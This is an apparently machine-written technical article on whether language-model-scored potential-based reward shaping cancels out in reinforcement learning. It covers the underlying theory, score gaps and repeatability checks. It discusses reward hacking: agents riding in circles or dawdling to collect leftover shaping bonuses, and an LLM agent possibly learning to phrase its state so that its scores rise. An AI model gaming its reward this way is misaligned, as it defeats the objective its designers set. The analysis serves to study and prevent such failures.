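# Testing whether reward shaping from a language model cancels out: re-scoring, rewording, loop sums and return gaps

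## What is supposed to cancel when a language model scores an agent's progress?

Reward shaping gives a reinforcement-learning agent extra rewards, on top of those from its task, so that it learns faster. In recent versions, a large language model uses a description of the agent's situation to score how close the agent is to its goal, and the agent receives the change in that score as a reward. A theorem from 1999 guarantees that these extra rewards cancel over an episode and leave the best behaviour unchanged, provided the score is a fixed function of the situation. A language model's score may not be fixed, because it can differ between calls or between wordings of the description for the same situation. Some of the extra rewards may then fail to cancel, and the agent may learn something other than the best behaviour. Nobody seems to have published a study that tests one model's scores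 for all of these failures, so the evidence comes from shaping theory, measurements of how repeatable model scores are, and a few working systems.

### Rewards, returns and sparse tasks

An agent is a program that acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an *episode* is one run of the task. The *discount factor* γ, a number no larger than 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. The *return* is the sum of an episode's discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

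The example throughout is a small key-and-door world. The agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and step onto a goal square behind it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. To keep the arithmetic short, each of the three achievements takes a single step. An agent that wastes no steps reaches the goal on the third, for a return of 0.99² = 0.9801. An agent that arrives on the tenth step gets 0.99⁹ = 0.9135, and one that never arrives gets 0.

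Rewards like these are *sparse*, which makes them hard to learn from. Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that every failed attempt has the same return, so nothing guides the search until the agent reaches the goal by chance. After a success, the agent still has to work out which of its many steps deserve credit. This makes it tempting to reward signs of progress along the way.

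### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, gave in to that temptation and reported what happened. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. According to the passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reproduces, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. Each lap contained a stretch towards the goal, which paid, and a stretch away from it, which cost nothing. (Some retellings, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) among them, have the bicycle circling the goal instead.)

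Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a step right nets +2 and a step left nets −1, so an agent that shuttles between two positions gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, an agent that keeps doing this eventually collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

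The remedy came from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Attach to every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, meant to say how promising the state is. Then pay the agent, for each move from s to s′, the *shaping reward*

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving back now subtracts as much reward as moving forward added. If the positions in Klassen's row have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step right still brings +3, but a step left brings −3, so the shuttling agent's gains cancel and only the penalty for its moves remains.

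Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the task's own rewards preserves the optimal policy for any function Φ. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the task's rewards, adding any extra reward without this potential form may produce a suboptimal policy unless one knows more about the environment.

### Why the payments cancel

Suppose the key-and-door states have these invented potentials: 0.2 at the start, 0.5 with the key in hand, 0.8 with the door open, and 0 at the goal. The goal has a potential of 0 even though it is the best state, for a reason explained below. The table covers the direct path.

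| Move | Shaping reward F | Discount weight | Contribution to the discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → key in hand | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295 | 1 | + 0.49500 − 0.20000 |
| key in hand → door open | 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.292 | 0.99 | + 0.78408 − 0.49500 |
| door open → goal | 0.99 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.800 | 0.9801 | + 0 − 0.78408 |

Look down the last column. The potential of "key in hand" enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives there and with a minus sign when it leaves, and discounting has brought both to the same size, 0.495. The same goes for "door open" and 0.78408. All that survives is −0.2, the potential of the start. This is *telescoping*, and it works for a path of any length T:

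Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summing from t = 0 to T − 1.

If the final potential is zero, every policy's return drops by the same Φ(s₀). The direct route falls from 0.9801 to 0.7801, the ten-step route from 0.9135 to 0.7135, and the agent that never arrives from 0 to −0.2. The order of the policies and the gaps between them don't change. If episodes begin in random states, the drop is the average of Φ(s₀), which no policy can influence. Klassen points out that because the shift is the same for all policies, good but imperfect ones stay exactly as far below the best as they were.

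The argument holds even if Φ is wrong. If an inaccurate potential gives "key in hand" 0.9 and "door open" 0.1, the shaping rewards become 0.691, −0.801 and −0.1, and their discounted sum is still −0.2. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) showed this numerically on a three-state world. They tried four potentials, including one with its sign flipped and one with values up to 20 times the task's reward, and the optimal policy was the same every time.

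A bad potential does slow learning. An agent that loses 0.801 for opening the door will take longer to learn that opening doors is worthwhile. Many learners keep a running estimate of the return that each action leads to. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner on shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates come from Φ, so the potential acts as an initial guess that experience can correct.

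### The conditions on the potential

The formula leaves a second term, γ^T Φ(s_T), and the guarantee holds only if that term vanishes. In a task that never ends, it vanishes as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is *bounded* (stays within a fixed range). Scores between 0 and 1 are bounded. At γ = 0.99, the weight on the potential after 1,000 steps is about 0.00004.

Shaping may not cancel when episodes end, because the last potential is still large enough to matter and the agent's choices decide which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the wrong ending for any γ above 10/99.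 Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops. The shaping term on the final step then removes everything the agent has gained from rising potentials.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes episodes that stop only because time runs out. Suppose the key-and-door world has a ten-step limit and a pit next to the goal, so that the last step succeeds half the time and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. Without shaping, trying is still worth 0.49, and standing at the open door is worth 0. But if the program leaves the potential at 0.8 when time runs out, standing still earns 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52 and trying earns only 0.29, so the better policy looks worse.

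The condition is easy to miss in practice, since a language model asked about a finished task will naturally answer with something near 1. Even Hounwanou and colleagues seem to have missed it in their numerical check. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the optimal value falls from 0.90 to 0.71. That figure fits only if the terminal state also has potential 1, which two steps at their γ of 0.9 discount to 0.81, giving 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. With a terminal potential of 0, the value would have been −0.10. The optimal policy did not change because finishing was the best thing to do in that environment anyway.

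The notation implies two more conditions. Φ has no time index, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays the same throughout training. The γ inside F must also be the γ of the return. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately breaks this second condition so that progress counts in itself. It computes F with γ but adds up the rewards with a smaller discount, γρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1, so each intermediate potential k steps away keeps a positive weight of γᵏ(1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹. With ρ = 0.5, the shaping rewards on the direct path above add up to +0.24 instead of −0.2. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained on outcomes alone. *Tev* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, also deliberately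 gives up the guarantee to reward partial progress, but it still ranks any attempt that passes above any that fails. Shaping rewards that don't cancel are therefore a problem for a designer who was counting on the cancellation, but they are not always a mistake.

### From state to score

Ng and colleagues had in mind potentials that a person writes down, such as the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals achieved. The language-model version replaces the formula with a series of steps, and at each step the result can stop being a function of the state alone. In the version that Hounwanou and colleagues specify completely, a program turns the state into a short text caption. It inserts the caption and the current subgoal into a prompt, which instructs the model to act as a progress estimator and reply with a single number in [0, 1]. The program then multiplies that number by a constant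 to get Φ and computes F.

The model that Zhao and colleagues use scores the whole history of the interaction, including past actions and tool outputs. In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the potential as program code before training, which removes the live calls, but that code also takes up to five past observations and actions as input. The same square with the same key in hand may therefore score differently depending on how the agent got there. The shaping rewards can still telescope if the history counts as part of the state and the program uses the same history to score the state on entering and on leaving. However, adding up the shaping rewards around a loop is more complicated, because an agent that walks in a circle returns to the same square with a different past.

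Hounwanou and colleagues assume that a given state always produces the same caption. The caption can omit details without breaking the guarantee, because states that share a caption get the same potential. Varying the wording for the same state is riskier. If the captioner writes "the agent holds the key" and a moment later "the key has been collected", the model may score the two sentences differently.

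The prompt also includes the current subgoal, and a change of subgoal can stop the scores from cancelling even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In the algorithm that Hounwanou and colleagues print, the shaping reward for a move scores both of its states against the subgoal in force when the move began. When the agent picks up the key, the program scores the state it reaches against "pick up the key". It then advances the subgoal to "open the door" and scores the same state against that as the start of the next move. If the model answers 1.0 and then 0.4, the two scores don't cancel, and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 stays in the sum, more than half the value of the goal. Their proof treats the subgoal as part of the state, which would require scoring the state reached against the *new* subgoal. Their pilot on a key-and-door puzzle could not have revealed the problem, because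 they ran it with shaping switched off and the agent never advanced past its first subgoal. Shaping needed two model calls per step, which would have taken weeks on their hardware.

Reading the score from the model's reply is mostly trivial. Hounwanou and colleagues clamp scores to the range from 0 to 1 and warn that the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of replies are malformed or out of range. The pattern of failures matters more than the percentage. A state whose reply always fails to parse still has a valid potential if it always gets the same default score, but if the reply fails only now and then, the state has no fixed potential because its score switches between the default and the parsed value.

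The same distinction applies to the model's judgement. When Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to place an agent's progress on an ordered list of milestones, the models were right about 75% of the time on average, compared with 15–20% for guessing. Their errors don't prevent cancellation if a model makes the same error every time it gets the same input. But a language model usually samples its output at random, so the same prompt can produce 0.5 on one call and 0.6 on the next. Whether this variation affects the agent's total reward depends on how often the program scores each state. Each state on the path contributes to two shaping rewards, one for entering it and one for leaving it. A program that scores each visit once and stores the number (*once-per-visit scoring*) uses the same value in both. A program that calls the model again for each reward (*twice-per-visit scoring*) may add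 0.99 × 0.5 when the agent picks up the key and subtract 0.99 × 0.6 a step later, a net loss of 0.099 that the agent's actions didn't cause.

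## Which scoring errors fail to cancel, and which can change what the agent learns?

Differences between arrival and departure scores, like the one that reduced the agent's reward by 0.099, may average out over many visits, or they may add up to more than the task's own reward. We can tell which by working out what is left of the shaping sum when each visit gets two scores.

Let Aₜ be the score that the model gives the state at step t when the agent arrives there, and Dₜ the score it gives the same state when the agent leaves. The shaping reward for the move from step t to step t + 1 is then γAₜ₊₁ − Dₜ. Over a path of T moves, the discounted sum is

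Σ γᵗ(γAₜ₊₁ − Dₜ) = γ^T A_T − D₀ + Σ γᵗ(Aₜ − Dₜ),

where the sum on the left runs from t = 0 to T − 1 and the sum on the right from t = 1 to T − 1. As before, a state's arrival and departure scores carry the same weight, γᵗ, so equal scores cancel. If they differ, γᵗ(Aₜ − Dₜ) stays behind.

The first two terms on the right are familiar. The program sets A_T to zero when the episode ends, and the agent cannot influence the score of its starting state. So anything that can go wrong between the start and the end is in the last sum, the leftover.

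### Wrong scores and noisy scores that cancel

If a model always gives a state the same wrong score, then Aₜ = Dₜ and the leftover is zero. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to moving through a force field such as gravity, where the energy needed depends on the start and end points but not the route.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much error an agent can tolerate. Their system asks a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal, trains a small network on the answers, and uses the network's output as the potential. For one test, they replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even when every answer was wrong, the agents learned to open a door with a robot arm. Adding a reward learned from such answers directly to the task's reward, instead of using the potential form, interfered with learning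 a good policy in three of the five tasks they compared.

That robustness comes partly from the network, which gives the same image the same number until the next round of training. An unreliable answer from the vision-language model therefore becomes a fixed error. A program that puts a language model's live answers straight into the formula lacks this protection.

Live answers can still cancel if each visit is scored only once, since Aₜ = Dₜ however random the number is. The number may differ the next time the agent visits the same state, but this doesn't prevent cancellation, because Aₜ and Dₜ are still equal within each visit.

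Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, tried this with random potentials. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. It lost 1 for every step and gained 100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new potential between 0 and 50, gave the agent the difference from the previous state's potential, and kept the new value for the next move. The shaping reward on a single move could therefore be anything from −50 to 50, compared with a step penalty of 1. In a second version, the potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from it. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, both kinds of agent learned the 41-step route. They took longer than an agent without shaping, as one would expect from potentials with no useful information.

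### Noise that averages out

Hounwanou and colleagues describe potential-based shaping as a safe way to use "imperfect or noisy" feedback from a language model. Their proof covers imperfect feedback, but it covers noisy feedback only if the program stores the first score for each visit and reuses it. Otherwise, their algorithm scores each visit twice, and the two scores can differ.

Suppose that the arrival score and the departure score are separate random draws with the same mean. The leftover is then almost never zero in any one episode, but it averages zero for every policy, even if the agent sees its scores and reacts to them. A high arrival score doesn't change the mean of the departure score, which is drawn afresh and always subtracted when the agent leaves. The expected returns of all policies drop by the same amount as before, so the optimal policy stays optimal.

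The noise does make that policy harder to find. If the scores vary around their mean with a standard deviation of σ, each visit adds 2σ²γ²ᵗ to the variance of the return. For an agent that wanders forever at γ = 0.99, the total is 98.5σ², which gives a standard deviation of nearly 10σ. With σ = 0.05, that is about half the value of the goal. If Devlin and Kudenko had drawn a second random potential whenever the agent left a state in their maze, the leftover on the 41-step route would have averaged zero with a standard deviation of about 129, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal.

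So a learner has to average over more episodes to tell a good policy from a slightly worse one, and with limited training it may settle on the worse one. More data would fix this learning failure.

The scores must be fresh draws with the same mean, though, and it is easy to break this condition by accident. Suppose a program saves money by storing and reusing each state's first arrival score, but still calls the model for every departure. If noise made a state's stored score 0.05 too high, that error is now permanent, so the agent gets a bonus of 0.05 on every visit and can keep returning to collect it.

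### A small gap that makes wandering pay

Now let the arrival score exceed the departure score by b on average. This is the arrival–departure gap. A rearrangement shows what it does to the agent's incentives. Writing A(s) and D(s) for the average scores of a state, the average shaping reward is

γA(s′) − D(s) = [γD(s′) − D(s)] + γ[A(s′) − D(s′)].

The first bracket is an ordinary shaping reward with D as its potential, and it cancels. The second is an extra reward of γb for entering s′, which no later term cancels. The agent is therefore learning the best policy for the task's reward plus this bonus, which may differ from the policy the designer wanted.

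In the key-and-door world, a gap of b = 0.02 in every state looks harmless next to a goal worth 1. But an agent that wanders forever collects it at every step:

0.02 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = bγ/(1 − γ) = 1.98.

That is nearly twice the reward for reaching the goal. The table gives the returns of three policies under each kind of scoring, with a starting potential of 0.2. The figures after ± are standard deviations for a single episode when σ is 0.05, and the last row excludes noise.

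| Scoring | Direct route | Ten-step route | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Fixed scores, right or wrong | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.20 |
| Noisy scores, once per visit | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | −0.20 ± 0.05 |
| Noisy scores, twice per visit, same mean | 0.78 ± 0.11 | 0.71 ± 0.21 | −0.20 ± 0.50 |
| Twice per visit, arrival score 0.02 higher | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.78 |

The last row reverses the order of the policies. The agent earns more the longer it takes, so more training will reinforce its slowness. This is the same problem as the bicycle that rode in circles, here with a gain of two hundredths per step.

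A time limit does not remove the incentive. If the episode stops after 50 steps, the best plan is to delay reaching the goal until the last step, for a return of 1.18 instead of 0.82. An evaluation that only counts successes would not detect the delay, because the agent still reaches the goal.

A negative gap penalizes the agent for every visit. This discourages dawdling, but it also gives the agent a reason to end the episode even without reaching the goal. If a pit one step from the start ends the episode with no reward, then at b = −0.02 the agent does better to enter the pit than to walk to a goal 42 or more steps away.

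How much a gap matters also depends on the task. In Müller and Kudenko's robot tasks, every episode lasts exactly 500 or 280 steps, whether or not the arm succeeds. A gap of 0.02 in every state would therefore add the same amount to every policy's return and leave the best policy unchanged. Only a gap that differs between states could change the best policy, such as one that appears when the gripper is near a handle. Even then, 0.02 would be small beside the task's own reward, which is 1 for each step the object is in its goal position. Gaps matter much more in a task that ends on success and gives its reward only once.

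### How the two scores come to differ

The most obvious source of a gap is asking the model about the old and new states in different ways. For example, a program might save a call by asking for both scores in one prompt, with the old state first. Each state then appears second when the agent arrives and first when it leaves, so any tendency to score one position higher produces a gap.

Such preferences can be strong. Müller and Kudenko took 100 images for each task and gave the vision-language model every pair in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons per task. On the four tasks with Ovis2, the model chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons, where an impartial judge would choose it in half. Qwen3-VL chose the first image more often on two kitchen tasks and the second more often on another, so correcting for the bias requires measuring it for each model and task. These were choices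 between images, so we can't tell from them how far a numerical score would move. Müller and Kudenko's system pairs the images at random, so the bias doesn't consistently favor the state the agent enters or the one it leaves, as it would if the scorer always put the new state second.

History can have a similar effect if the two scores are based on different histories. The formula that Zhao and colleagues use avoids this, but a less careful program might build each prompt only when it calls the model. The agent may have written down its plan for the next move before the program requests the departure score. A sensible plan could then lead the model to score the agent as further along, which would penalize the agent for planning well. Worse, when the agent is itself a language model, it writes part of the text that determines its scores. Training could then reward it for sounding confident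 when it arrives at a state and doubtful when it leaves.

A coarse scoring scale can also hide a gap. In one of Zhao and colleagues' two test environments, guessing had a 20% success rate, which suggests the model had about five milestones to choose from. If these are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, neighbouring milestones are 0.25 apart, so scoring the arrival one milestone too high on 8% of visits is enough to produce a gap of 0.02. The two scores would agree exactly on the other 92%, so someone checking a few examples would probably find nothing wrong.

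A fallback value for unreadable replies can also create a gap, if replies fail more often on one side. Suppose the program records a 0 whenever it can't read the score, and this happens on 2.5% of departures but never on arrivals, perhaps because the departure prompt is longer. In a state that the model otherwise scores at 0.8, the program then fails to subtract that 0.8 once in 40 visits, which again makes an average gap of 0.02. If failures were equally common on both sides, the average gap would be zero. At the 1% limit on failures that Hounwanou and colleagues suggest, the average gap can be at most 0.01. Wandering forever would then earn up to 0.99, about as much as reaching the goal, though that worst case is unlikely.

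If the subgoal changes between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure, or if the code omits γ, the shaping rewards leave a remainder even when the model's scores are perfectly repeatable.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want the potential to change. They may improve the prompt halfway through training, switch to a newer model, or retrain a network on better data. Before 2012, the proofs covered only potentials that stay fixed, and some researchers believed that an agent could not settle on a policy before its shaping rewards did. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. They gave the potential a time index and defined the shaping reward as

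F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The potential may change as often as anyone likes, provided that the agent leaves each state at the number it had on entering. This is once-per-visit scoring, and the sum telescopes for the same reason. If the program looks up the potential again on departure and the potential has changed in the meantime, the difference stays in the sum.

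Designers often fade out the shaping by multiplying each shaping reward by a weight w that shrinks during training, which breaks this rule slightly. Bahrpeyma points out that the weight has to be part of the potential, making the shaping reward γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s). With the shortcut wₜ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], the agent enters a state at one weight and leaves it at the next, so each visit leaves a gap of (wₜ₋₁ − wₜ)Φ(s). The size of the gap depends on the schedule. If the weight falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps and Φ is at most 1, the gap is at most 0.00001 per visit, and even an agent that wanders forever earns less than 0.001 from it. If the designer switches the shaping off all at once in the middle of an episode, the agent keeps the full potential of its current state, but this happens only once.

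Changing potentials cause more trouble for agents that learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves that they reuse. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the shaping rewards in the buffer after the potential changes. If the program refreshes only the arrival score, the two scores come from different potentials and the guarantee no longer holds. If it refreshes both scores with the same new potential, each version of the buffer is a valid shaping problem with a fixed potential, but the learner faces a series of such problems, so its learning target keeps changing.

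Müller and Kudenko recompute the rewards in their buffer after each round of training and cite Devlin and Kudenko for the guarantee. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the description which of the two updates they use, so he reports their guarantee as unverified. Müller and Kudenko's algorithm recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated network, which most naturally means recomputing both scores. If so, every version of the buffer has the right optimal policy, though not because of Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem.

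Re-scoring a buffer with live calls to a language model creates another problem. The buffer stores moves separately, so each visited state appears twice, as the end of one move and the beginning of the next. A program that re-scores the buffer move by move will call the model twice for the same visit, even if it scored each visit only once while the agent was acting.

Cancellation also guarantees less when several agents learn together. Devlin and Kudenko gave random potentials to two agents in a coordination game with several *Nash equilibria*, outcomes that neither agent can improve on by changing its own behaviour alone. The agents learned the best joint behaviour less than 10% of the time without shaping, and more often with random shaping because the noise changed what they explored. They settled only on equilibria of the original game, as the guarantee requires, but the shaping influenced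 which one they reached.

### A published guarantee that failed

Matching the two scores is not quite enough, as the history of one method shows. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method to save people from having to invent potentials. An expert would give advice such as "reward every move to the right or down", and the method was meant to translate it into a potential. The agent learns a second set of estimates alongside its usual ones. These predict the future advice rewards with their sign flipped, and the latest estimates serve as the potential. Because advice is about actions, the potential Φ(s, a) depends on the action as well as the state.

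The program uses the same number for each state and action on arrival and on departure, so the intermediate terms cancel and only the potential of the first state and action remains. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that shaping therefore shifts the value of every action by its *initial* potential, Φ₀(s, a). If all the estimates start at zero, the shift is zero and the best policy stays the same. In their test on a 20 × 20 grid, an agent using this method learned much faster than one without advice. An agent that received the advice as a plain reward did worse and worse because it had found a way to collect the reward without going to the goal.

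Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake five years later. The shift equals the initial potential only for the agent's first action. At any later step t, the value of an action shifts by its current potential, Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, actions available in the same state can shift by different amounts, and the best one may no longer have the highest value. A potential that depended only on the state would be harmless, because it would shift all of those actions equally.

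Harutyunyan and colleagues also proved in the original paper that, once the estimates have settled, the shaping reward equals the expert's advice on average. The agent is then effectively learning from the task's reward plus an arbitrary extra reward. Ng and colleagues had shown in 1999 that no general guarantee can cover that case.

The original experiments could not have revealed the problem, because they used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid in which the expert rewards moves away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method failed to learn the shortest path, and more exploration did not help. When the agents added the current potential back before choosing an action, they learned the path. But with this correction, good advice slowed learning down. The potential the agents added back was more recent than the one that had shaped their earlier rewards, and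 the difference discouraged the moves the expert had recommended.

A language-model potential would have the same flaw if its prompt included the action the agent is about to take. Asking "how promising is it to open the door now?" scores the action as well as the state. Even if the model's answers were perfectly consistent and every intermediate score canceled, the one remaining score would still depend on what the agent chooses to do.

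## Does the same description get the same score twice?

The key-and-door example assumed that a model's scores for one unchanged description vary with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. The re-scoring check measures that spread by sending the model the same description many times. Any spread must come from the model or from the software and hardware that run it, because the wording never changes.

### Running the check

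The states should come from the agent's own trajectories, some from early in training and some from late. Invented descriptions tend to be clear-cut, such as an agent standing one step from the goal with the door open, and models usually score clear-cut cases more consistently than borderline ones. It helps to sample pairs of consecutive states, so that the noise can be compared with how much the score normally changes in one step.

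This check requires saving the complete request for each state and resending it byte for byte. If the prompt contains a timestamp, a step counter or a list of objects whose order varies, the check will test rewording instead. Comparing hashes (short codes calculated from the text) will show whether anything has changed. Hashes are also worth comparing between the request the program sends when the agent enters a state and the one it sends when the agent leaves. If those two requests differ, the model may score them differently on average, and repeating either one will not reveal the difference.

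The test sends each request several times within an hour, in shuffled order, and then again on other days. The number of repeats depends on the smallest error that would matter and needs a separate calculation. The spread within an hour matters most when the program calls the model on arrival at a state and again on departure, since those calls are usually seconds apart. A shift between days matters when the program stores scores and reuses them later.

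The calls should also run with as many requests in parallel as training will send. Any cache that stores replies should be off. Otherwise the second call returns a copy of the first reply, and the spread is zero however noisy the model is.

The log for each call should include the time, the model version named in the reply, the request settings and the raw reply text. Unreadable replies should stay in the data, and the test should retry until a reply can be parsed only if training will do the same. If training substitutes a default score for an unreadable reply, the spread should include that default, because the agent will receive it.

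### Comparing the noise with a single step

Two numbers summarize the results. The first is the *within-state standard deviation*, which estimates σ. It is the square root of the average, over all states, of the variance in each state's repeated scores.

The *intraclass correlation* compares the noise with the differences between states:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ²),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the states' true average scores. (With n calls per state, the variance of the observed averages overstates σ_b² by σ²/n, so subtract that first.) An ICC of 1 means that repeated scores are identical, and an ICC of 0 means that the scores contain nothing but noise. It is also the correlation to expect between two rounds of single calls on the same states.

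Suppose the states' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The ICC is then 0.0625/0.065, or about 0.96. That is reliable enough to tell the beginning of a task from the end, but a shaping reward depends on the difference between two neighbouring states. If the score should rise from 0 to 1 over 50 steps, neighbours are only 0.02 apart on average. The difference between two fresh scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 = 0.071, so if the noise is normally distributed, the worse state gets the higher score about 39% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

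The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise, keeping the spread across states at 0.25.

| Noise σ | ICC | Wrong order, states 0.02 apart | Wrong order, states 0.10 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 8% | almost never |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 24% | almost never |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 39% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 44% | 24% |

The ICC also depends on which states are in the sample. Adding a few hopeless states and a few nearly finished ones would raise it without reducing the noise in the scores. It is therefore more useful to report σ divided by the typical change in average score from one state to the next. Noise of 0.05 would rarely reverse a comparison in the key-and-door world, where each achievement raises the potential by 0.3, but it would often do so in the 50-step task.

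These reversals don't change which policy is best, but they mean individual shaping rewards give the agent little guidance, even with once-per-visit scoring.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model scored 30 responses five times each at three settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the rank correlation between the average scores and the intended levels stayed near 0.88 at all three settings. The responses came from levels −3, 0 and +3, which are far enough apart that averages of five noisy scores still fell in roughly the right order.

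### Asking a model how well a solution is going

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested repeatability while studying whether a model could tell from a partly finished solution if the final answer would be right. This task is very close to scoring an agent's progress, because the chance of eventual success is a natural potential.

One model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. Zhu and Zhang showed a second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a solution. They ran it at temperature 0 and calculated a probability of success from the probabilities it assigned to two answer labels. They set their standards for repeatability in advance and planned to study progress only if the model met them, which it never did. They logged 52,988 request attempts across the two campaigns, but the results below come from much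 smaller samples.

In the first campaign, 136 of the measurements were repeated during the same run. The median change in the estimated probability was 0.0067, within the limit of 0.03. But when the four solutions to each problem were ranked by these probabilities, the median correlation between the first and repeat rankings was 0.40 over 31 groups, below the required 0.90.

The scores were stable but the rankings were not, because the four solutions to each problem usually got nearly the same score. The highest and lowest scores typically differed by 0.0114, and the two closest by less than a billionth. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of problems caused this, and a simulation showed that even averaging 500 samples per measurement would not have met the standard. The rankings repeated best halfway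 through the solutions, with a median correlation of 0.77, and not at all at the first quarter or the end. Early on, the solutions had not diverged, and by the end the model had the answers in its input, so equally correct solutions got nearly the same score.

The 0.40 comes from comparing different attempts at the same stage, so it does not carry over directly to shaping, which compares successive stages of one attempt. The size of the changes is more informative. Half were below 0.0067, but 5% were above 0.080 and the largest was 0.167. If every description had the same normally distributed noise, with the same median, only 5% of changes would exceed about 0.02. So a minority of descriptions must be much noisier than the rest, which an average over states can hide. If the agent spends much of its time in one of those states, its return will be noisier than the average would lead one to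 expect.

For the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang asked a model to rank ten solutions in one reply, again at temperature 0. At least 24 hours later, they resent 100 byte-identical requests. The model returned the same complete ranking for 78 of them, short of the required 99. The top choice was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings agreed. The figure for complete rankings is lower because a ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and a single swap makes the whole ranking count as different.

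Waiting overnight made no measurable difference to agreement, though Zhu and Zhang had at first blamed the day's delay for the disagreements. They then sent the 100 requests in five batches on each of two days, and the median agreement was 80.5% between batches from the same day and 80.0% between batches from different days. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Some days were slightly worse than others, with same-day agreement ranging from 78% to 82.5%, and nothing in the records would have identified a bad day beforehand.

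The problem appeared on four providers' services, where median same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%. One request to DeepSeek's model produced the same malformed reply in all ten batches, but a failure that consistent would be harmless in a shaping program.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature determines how the software chooses among them. At temperature 1, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0, it takes the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time if the model always calculates exactly the same probabilities.

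The same description may get different scores on a shared server. The server processes requests from many users together in *batches*, and the batch size can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. Usually this has no visible effect, but if "0.5" and "0.6" are almost equally probable outputs, a tiny difference can move the score by 0.1. This can happen at many more tokens when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a score, and one changed token can alter everything that follows.

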